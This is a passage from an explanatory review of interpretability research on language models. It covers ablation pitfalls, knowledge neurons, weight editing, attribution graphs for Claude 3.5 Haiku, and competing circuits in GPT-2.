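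| Model | Unmodified | Most common value | Average | Zero | Random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Pochinkov and colleagues argue that replacing a neuron's activation with a constant removes the information it carried and may also give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. Every constant removes the same information, so any difference in harm between constants comes from the unusual inputs. The constant that does the least harm is therefore the best choice for measuring how much the information contributed. No constant was best in every case. When they replaced 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, accuracy was 11.2% with zero as the constant and 6.4% with the most common activation value.

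Values from random inputs did the most damage in this table, but these inputs were strings of random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels. Activation patching normally uses a closely matched comparison input, which causes much less disruption and measures only the effect of what differs between the two inputs. A neuron that detects a question about countries would have the same activation on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, so patching it would change nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

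The choice of model output also matters. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) replaced each attention head's output with its average and recorded how much the loss rose. The models were solving school maths problems by writing out their reasoning before answering. Mishra ranked the heads once by the rise in loss on the final answer and once by the rise in loss on the reasoning.

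The answer ranking was almost useless. A model has usually stated its final answer in the reasoning already and only has to copy it, so there is hardly any loss to measure. Mishra then removed the 40 lowest-ranked of the 336 heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower with the answer ranking than with the reasoning ranking. The gap was 32.2 points in a second model of the same size, but results for two models with 7 billion parameters were inconclusive. Both rankings used effects measured by ablation, so errors in a gradient estimate can't explain the gap.

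### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also change how the rest of the network behaves. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token if every later layer keeps its original output. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the ablation, when the outputs of later layers can change too. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one might expect it to be at least as large because ablation could also disrupt later layers.

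Later layers made up for part of the loss. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the logit. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and after an ablation they lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer there that directly added 10 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by about 3.

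A component in constant use can have no measured effect. Suppose the output is x plus a backup, which outputs 0 while x has its normal value and supplies that value if x changes. In the intact network, x supplies the whole output. Ablating x doesn't change the output, because the backup takes over. Ablating the backup doesn't change it either, because the backup was already at 0.

Whether this counts as a false negative depends on the question. Zero is the right answer for someone asking what the model would lose without x, but it is badly misleading about how the model normally produces its output. The direct effect is better for that second purpose, and it takes little compute to calculate for every component. But Kramár and colleagues point out that it misses anything that works only through later components, which in a language model includes everything at tokens before the last one.

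McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their 70% figure is not an estimate for single neurons. They also rule out dropout as an explanation for the backups. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might encourage spare capacity, but this model was trained without it.

### One neuron or a hundred

A single neuron's effect may also be too small to measure. Mishra tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Ablating one neuron changed the loss for the reasoning by a median of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in absolute value. The noise floor was about four times as large, at 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Mishra estimated it from sham changes about the size of a rounding error.

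Mishra also measured the effects on two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings, both for single neurons and for groups.

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra then compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of its members' single effects. Ablating the group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases. The sum of the single effects was negative in all 50, indicating a net decrease in loss. The sums were also typically about ten times as large in magnitude as the group effects.

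The measurements support the conclusion that nobody can predict a group's effect by adding up single-neuron measurements this small, but not Mishra's stronger conclusion that the effects of single neurons cancel one another. If every single measurement had the same error of −5 × 10⁻⁵, half the noise floor, a sum of 100 would be off by −5 × 10⁻³, about 200 times the median single effect. Such a shared error could well explain why all 50 sums were negative, since purely random errors would have made some of them positive.

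For this model, a neuron's exact rank in a list of top neurons is not very reliable if it is based on individual effects of this size. The list may still be useful as a set. When Mishra ablated the top 1% of neurons, the loss on the reasoning rose by 0.70, while ablating random groups of up to 10% raised it by at most 0.085. A few neurons could also have large effects even though the median is below the noise floor, and a list of top neurons is meant to find those few.

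Onami and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked neurons by activation times gradient. In Qwen3-8B, setting the top 0.5% of neurons to zero lowered accuracy on maths problems from 80.1% to 0.8%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 74.9%. But in the models where they varied the number of neurons, zeroing the top 100 or fewer barely lowered accuracy. The sharp fall came somewhere between the top 100 and the top 1,000.

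The random controls were noisy. Removing random neurons from Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy on Swiss law questions from 14.2% to 43.6%, so small differences in these experiments mean little. In the two Qwen3 models, removing the neurons for one task brought accuracy on nearly every other task close to zero, so those neurons were not specific to that task.

Some behaviours depend on very few neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By the end of training, 18 of its 131,072 feed-forward neurons and one attention head carried most of the signal. Choosing between two verbs is a much narrower task than writing a solution to a maths problem, where the loss averages over many different tokens. Mishra's threshold of about 100 neurons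 comes from one model and one kind of measurement, and is not a minimum for every behaviour.

### Estimates as a first filter

The best defence of gradient-based estimates is that researchers should use them to decide what to measure. Yao and colleagues call their attribution method a "hypothesis generator". They ranked the neurons, then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that together passed two tests. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying in their activations from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural had to produce at least half of the shift caused by changing the subject itself.

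Measuring a single neuron's effect is more informative than masking a large set of neurons and measuring the drop in accuracy. Yamamoto and colleagues masked fewer than 1% of neurons and lowered scores on tests of cultural knowledge by up to 30%, with much smaller effects on general language tests. Their result shows that the set matters for more than one test, but a large set can matter even if most of the neurons in it don't.

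Measuring effects after estimating them is a good way to remove false positives. A researcher patches the highest-ranked components one at a time and discards those that have no effect. Syed and colleagues found better circuits when they filtered connections with attribution patching and then ran ACDC on the remaining ones than when they used attribution patching alone.

The filter can miss components with sizeable effects, because nobody measures the ones it ranks low. Spot checks help only a little. If someone ablated 300 randomly chosen low-ranked neurons and found no sizeable effect, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-ranked neurons had one. In a model with 250,880 neurons, there could still be about 2,500 low-ranked neurons with sizeable effects.

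Kramár and colleagues check more efficiently by patching many random subsets of the low-ranked components. They compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. The difference gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any missed effect. They found the largest false negative reasonably early when they used this check on one pair of prompts.

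The check assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up. Compensation by later layers can break this assumption, as can any strong interaction between neurons. The limit may then be too low, and the filter and the check can both miss an important component. Researchers can test the assumption on a small scale by patching some components separately and then together, and comparing the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect.

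## From important parts to the steps of a computation

After researchers measure which neurons affect an output, they still have to find out what those neurons represent and how they work together. In the add-and-cap alarm, for example, ablation can locate the capping neuron, but researchers need its activations to see what it represents and its outgoing weight to see how the network uses it.

Each of these findings needs its own evidence. Hu and colleagues point out that a system can represent information without using it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can also encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they learned.

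### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to locate individual facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. BERT has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and they looked for the few that matter when it completes a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their search had four steps:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the same fact.
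2. For each prompt, compute an IG score for every neuron. The output is the probability of the correct answer, and the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value in 20 steps.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top neuron.
4. Keep only those that pass for most of the prompts, about 70%, since neurons that respond to the wording should drop out when the wording changes.

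They adjusted the last threshold to leave two to five neurons per fact on average. For comparison, they ran the same search with each neuron's activation as its score.

| | Neurons chosen by IG | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability of the right answer, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in probability of the right answer, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
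| Average activation, web text that mentions the subject and the answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation, random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |
| Neurons shared by two facts about different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The neurons with the highest activations were active on almost any text, and removing them had little effect. On text about the fact, the neurons selected using IG were a fifth as active, yet zeroing them had about 20 times the effect.

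The zeroing result partly follows from how Dai and colleagues chose the neurons. A single neuron's IG score equals the effect of zeroing it, so they chose neurons that each lowered the probability when zeroed, and then showed that zeroing them together lowered it too. The tests with doubled activations and with new text from the web are more independent of that choice.

They also tried to change BERT's answers. For each fact, they edited the outgoing weights of about four neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. In each of four other tests, they erased a whole relation, such as place of birth, by zeroing the outgoing weights of 20 neurons. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by 1% to 10% on other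 relations.

These edits are good evidence that the neurons are active at the right moment and can influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the neurons held the fact. Adding a large multiple of the vector for "Rome" to a neuron's outgoing weights will push the model towards "Rome" whenever that neuron is active, whatever the neuron contributed before. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they barely explored how the neurons interact. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, note more generally that attribution finds the neurons that are important for a prediction but doesn't show what concepts those neurons have learned.

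### Grammar neurons and failed edits

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which it had to choose between, for example, "those horses" and "that horses". One neuron had high scores for "this" and "that", and another had high scores for "these" and "those". The search localised facts and grammar about equally well, in the same upper layers.

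Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that were not part of the search, such as "several" and "both", which suggests that the neuron represents grammatical number. But the probability of "scattered" also fell significantly, and that word appears more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons reflect how often words occur together, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

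The interventions also rarely changed BERT's choice. The largest drop in accuracy on the grammar tests was from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME, a later method that edits the weights of a middle layer, almost always changes the answer to the prompt it targets, but Niu and colleagues found that the change doesn't extend far beyond that prompt. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

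This counts against the idea that the edited weights hold the fact in a general form that the model uses for every question about it. Whether it also counts against stored knowledge depends on what one means by knowledge. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, in which case the edit changed one stored copy of the fact and left the other unchanged.

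Knowing where a fact matters may also be a poor guide to where to edit it. ROME's creators chose where to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model gave a wrong answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Niu and colleagues report that in 2023 Hase and colleagues found discrepancies between the results of this method and the effects of ROME edits.

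This mismatch can occur even in a simple system. Suppose one layer looks up a capital and a later layer copies it to the output. Overwriting either layer can change the answer, so a successful edit shows where someone can intervene, which may not be where the model looks up the fact. Hase and colleagues concluded that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues argue that existing accounts are too incomplete to support that conclusion because they focus on feed-forward layers and neglect the rest of the circuit.

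### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is meant to show how the parts combine. It shows the intermediate quantities behind one output on one prompt, with a number on each connection between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the version described here in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They don't use the model's own neurons as the parts, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Instead, they train a replacement for the feed-forward layers. Its units are called features (the word does not mean input features here), and only a few of them are active at a time. For layer ℓ, which receives the internal state x(ℓ), the feature activations are:

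a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones, so the replacement's estimate of the feed-forward output at layer m is:

ŷ(m) = Σ over ℓ ≤ m of W_dec(ℓ→m) × a(ℓ)

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(m) and the real output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average.

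The replacement is only an approximation. For an experimental model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adapt the replacement to each prompt. They add error terms equal to the difference between each layer's actual and estimated outputs. They also fix the attention patterns, and the divisors that the model uses to normalise its activations, at their values on that prompt. The adapted replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because these adjustments guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

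With these parts held fixed, an active feature s affects the total entering a later feature t in a straight line. The connection between them gets the score:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here w(s→t) is the gradient of t's total with respect to s's activation, so the score is activation times gradient. In the dog network from the first section, the snout's connection to the face neuron would have a score of 2 × 1 = 2, and the fur's connection would have a score of 1. These scores and the constant of −1 add up to the neuron's total of 2. The scores are exact here because there is no nonlinearity between these features.

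A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts that have little influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the absolute values of the scores and rescale them so that the connections entering each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of connections, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

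The exponent of A is the number of connections in the path. For example, if a feature supplies half the input to the output, and a token supplies 80% of that feature's input, the path from the token through the feature to the output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group those that play similar roles. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the features' contributions inside that model. Usually they set each activation in a group to the negative of its original value and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

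The graph uses attribution as part of a mechanistic explanation. Its connections are attribution scores, but they run between labelled intermediate quantities instead of directly from the input to the output, and researchers test them with interventions.

The scores have some predictive value. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features and measured the effects on other features, those effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output much better than its activation size did.

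Some of the other supporting evidence is less informative than it looks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) warn that their way of intervening guarantees that some direct effects in the layers where they intervene will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which favours results that confirm the graph.

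### Adding 36 and 59

Such a graph can show more than a score for each token, as an addition problem illustrates. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

Suppose someone uses SHAP to explain the probability of "95", replacing a missing number with a random one from 0 to 99. If the model always adds correctly, each number gets a score of almost exactly half, here 0.495, as with modular addition. The scores are the same whether the model carries digits, looks up the answer in a table or does something else.

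Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths through the model. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path works out the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths can identify the answer. For example, if "near 92" covers 88 to 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

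To label these features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. When they had relied on a few examples from ordinary text, they had mislabeled a "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5".

The "6 plus 9" feature belongs to a type that Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, because they match particular inputs to a result, much as people memorise single-digit sums. There is a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step like this. A feature's total is a contribution from one number plus a contribution from the other plus a constant, so:

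total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

A feature active for every sum of 5 would need positive totals on the left. At least one total on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the path for the last digit and left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the approximate sizes of the numbers suppressed the estimate but not the last digit.

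The exact wrong answers are less convincing evidence. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have led to 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the digits.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a better test after finding that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active in academic references, where the model has to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998. This tests what the features represent as well as whether they matter, because the new final digit can be predicted from the features' labels.

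When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. But the graph for that prompt contained the same parallel paths as before, so a model's description of its own method is not a substitute for examining the computation.

A computation may still have more than one good description. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain addition in language models through periodic patterns, including ones that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues, who cite this work, consider their own features to be essentially higher- and lower-precision versions of that method, and note that their features are not guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

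### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is the replacement's reconstruction error, which averaged 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph contains this error as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace a path back through them. In one example, a user used scrambled letters to ask for malicious software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

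The graphs also leave out part of the computation because they treat attention patterns as fixed. In one prompt, a user asked when the Second World War ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model chose B, and the graph traced this to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because the model apparently did so by attending to the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

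Inactive features are also missing, although their inactivity can produce the answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

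A standard graph of the answer "Basketball" omits any "can't answer" feature that the familiar name has suppressed. This resembles the encoded absences found in image classifiers, but in a language model. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to choose from tens of millions of inactive features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea by changing features on both prompts. Activating the features for familiar names on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make it refuse, and the other interventions needed activations much stronger than normal. They acknowledge that they have found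 only part of the mechanism.

The replacement model may also reach the right outputs by different steps than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the adapted replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Long paths in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, unless interventions have tested them.

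### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different mechanisms can produce the same attribution scores, which is a serious objection to using the scores as mechanistic evidence. Similarly, if several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, finding one of them does not establish that the model uses it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 for alternative sets of connections that could perform the names task, in which the model works out which of two people received something. They first found one set that could perform the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of its connections.

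The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one set. This overlap is small but about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance.

They then found 20 sets that performed well, and the number of connections common to all of them kept falling as they added more sets. One set had only three connections. When they excluded any one of the three, they could still find another set that performed well, so none of the three was necessary.

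This is strong evidence against calling any one of these sets *the* circuit for the task, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses all of them. The search is itself a kind of training, because it adjusts which of about 32,500 connections to keep until the remaining network can do the task. It could therefore assemble a working set that the intact network doesn't use for the task.

One of their own checks gives some reason for caution. When they removed the 1,158 connections of one set, the remaining network chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the other set's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are disproportionately important, or the other set works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

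Chen and colleagues do not think their results invalidate the search for circuits. They regard each set as one of many valid ways to carry out the task, and they distinguish these from the backup mechanisms that take over after an ablation.

### When a better score means a worse circuit

Researchers use scores to choose between candidate circuits, so the scores need testing. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how often a standard faithfulness score gives a better rating to the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

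To calculate this score, researchers replace every signal from outside the circuit and measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the intact model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. Geng and colleagues also recorded how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the intact model. For this second measure, they always took the replacement signals from other prompts.

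They started with circuits from published studies and swapped some components for others to make variants of the same size, so no search method could be responsible for the result. The table shows how often the KL score ranked the worse of two variants above the better one, for three kinds of replacement signal.

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
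| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Picking at random would be wrong about half the time. The score is wrong much less often when the replacements are signals from other prompts, but slightly more often on the task with years when the replacements are zeros. In that case, the circuits that the score wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.52 percentage points less accurate than the alternatives.

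Mistakes were more common among circuits produced by four automatic search methods. With signals from other prompts, the worse circuit got the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. A better search would not fix this, because it would only find circuits with higher scores.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it handles unusual inputs. They selected 100 persistent mistakes and found that restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 cases. This shows that distortion contributes to such mistakes, but not what share of all mistakes it causes, because they selected the cases.

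Some of the disagreements may not be mistakes. Suppose the intact model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% picks the other answer with a KL divergence of only 0.0008, while a circuit that gives them 95% and 5% picks the same answer with a divergence of 0.80. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is the better explanation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ in this way. The average loss was only 1 to 4 percentage points in the four tasks when the signals came from other prompts, but the losses of 25 points are harder to dismiss.

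Their results are also relevant to the alternative circuits in GPT-2, which Chen and colleagues tested mainly by setting everything outside the circuit to zero. A circuit that performs perfectly under this test may do so partly because the setting is artificial.

### Stricter inference and the limits of understanding

Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what each result establishes before making a larger claim. They argue that researchers should treat the choice of parts, whether neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis, because finding interesting neurons doesn't show that neurons are the right level of description. Researchers who assign a role to a component should also predict which later quantities will change when the component changes and which will not. The switch from 1995 to 1998 in the journal example meets this standard better than a general drop in accuracy would.

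Researchers need to compare several interventions to find out how parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that were preparing a movement. When experimenters silenced a planning area in one half of the brain, activity there was disturbed but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. These results suggest that each half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers could test two alternative circuits in a language model similarly by disabling each separately and then both together, while leaving the rest of the model running.

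A more sceptical view is that better methods won't be enough, because large models may not have mechanisms that a person can understand. Chen and colleagues, whose findings support a version of this view, argue that behaviour in language models comes from a dense mixture of competing and partly redundant mechanisms, so attributing it to one small, indispensable circuit is too simple.

The attribution graphs also give the sceptics some support. A pruned graph for a single token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that it is hard to turn one into a short account without simplifying it. Even a label such as "say 'during'" can be too simple. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

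One reply is that the details may vary while the overall method stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, although different components carried it out. If that is common, 20 sets of connections need not be 20 different explanations. Chen and colleagues showed that their sets contain different connections, but not whether the sets also carry out different steps.

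Another reply is that many questions don't require an account of the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas internally when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence for an intermediate step, even though they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin and left much of the graph unexplained.

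The second reply is convincing when the question is whether a model uses a particular step. It helps much less if someone needs to rule out other influences on the answer, because the error nodes, attention patterns and inactive features could all contain them.
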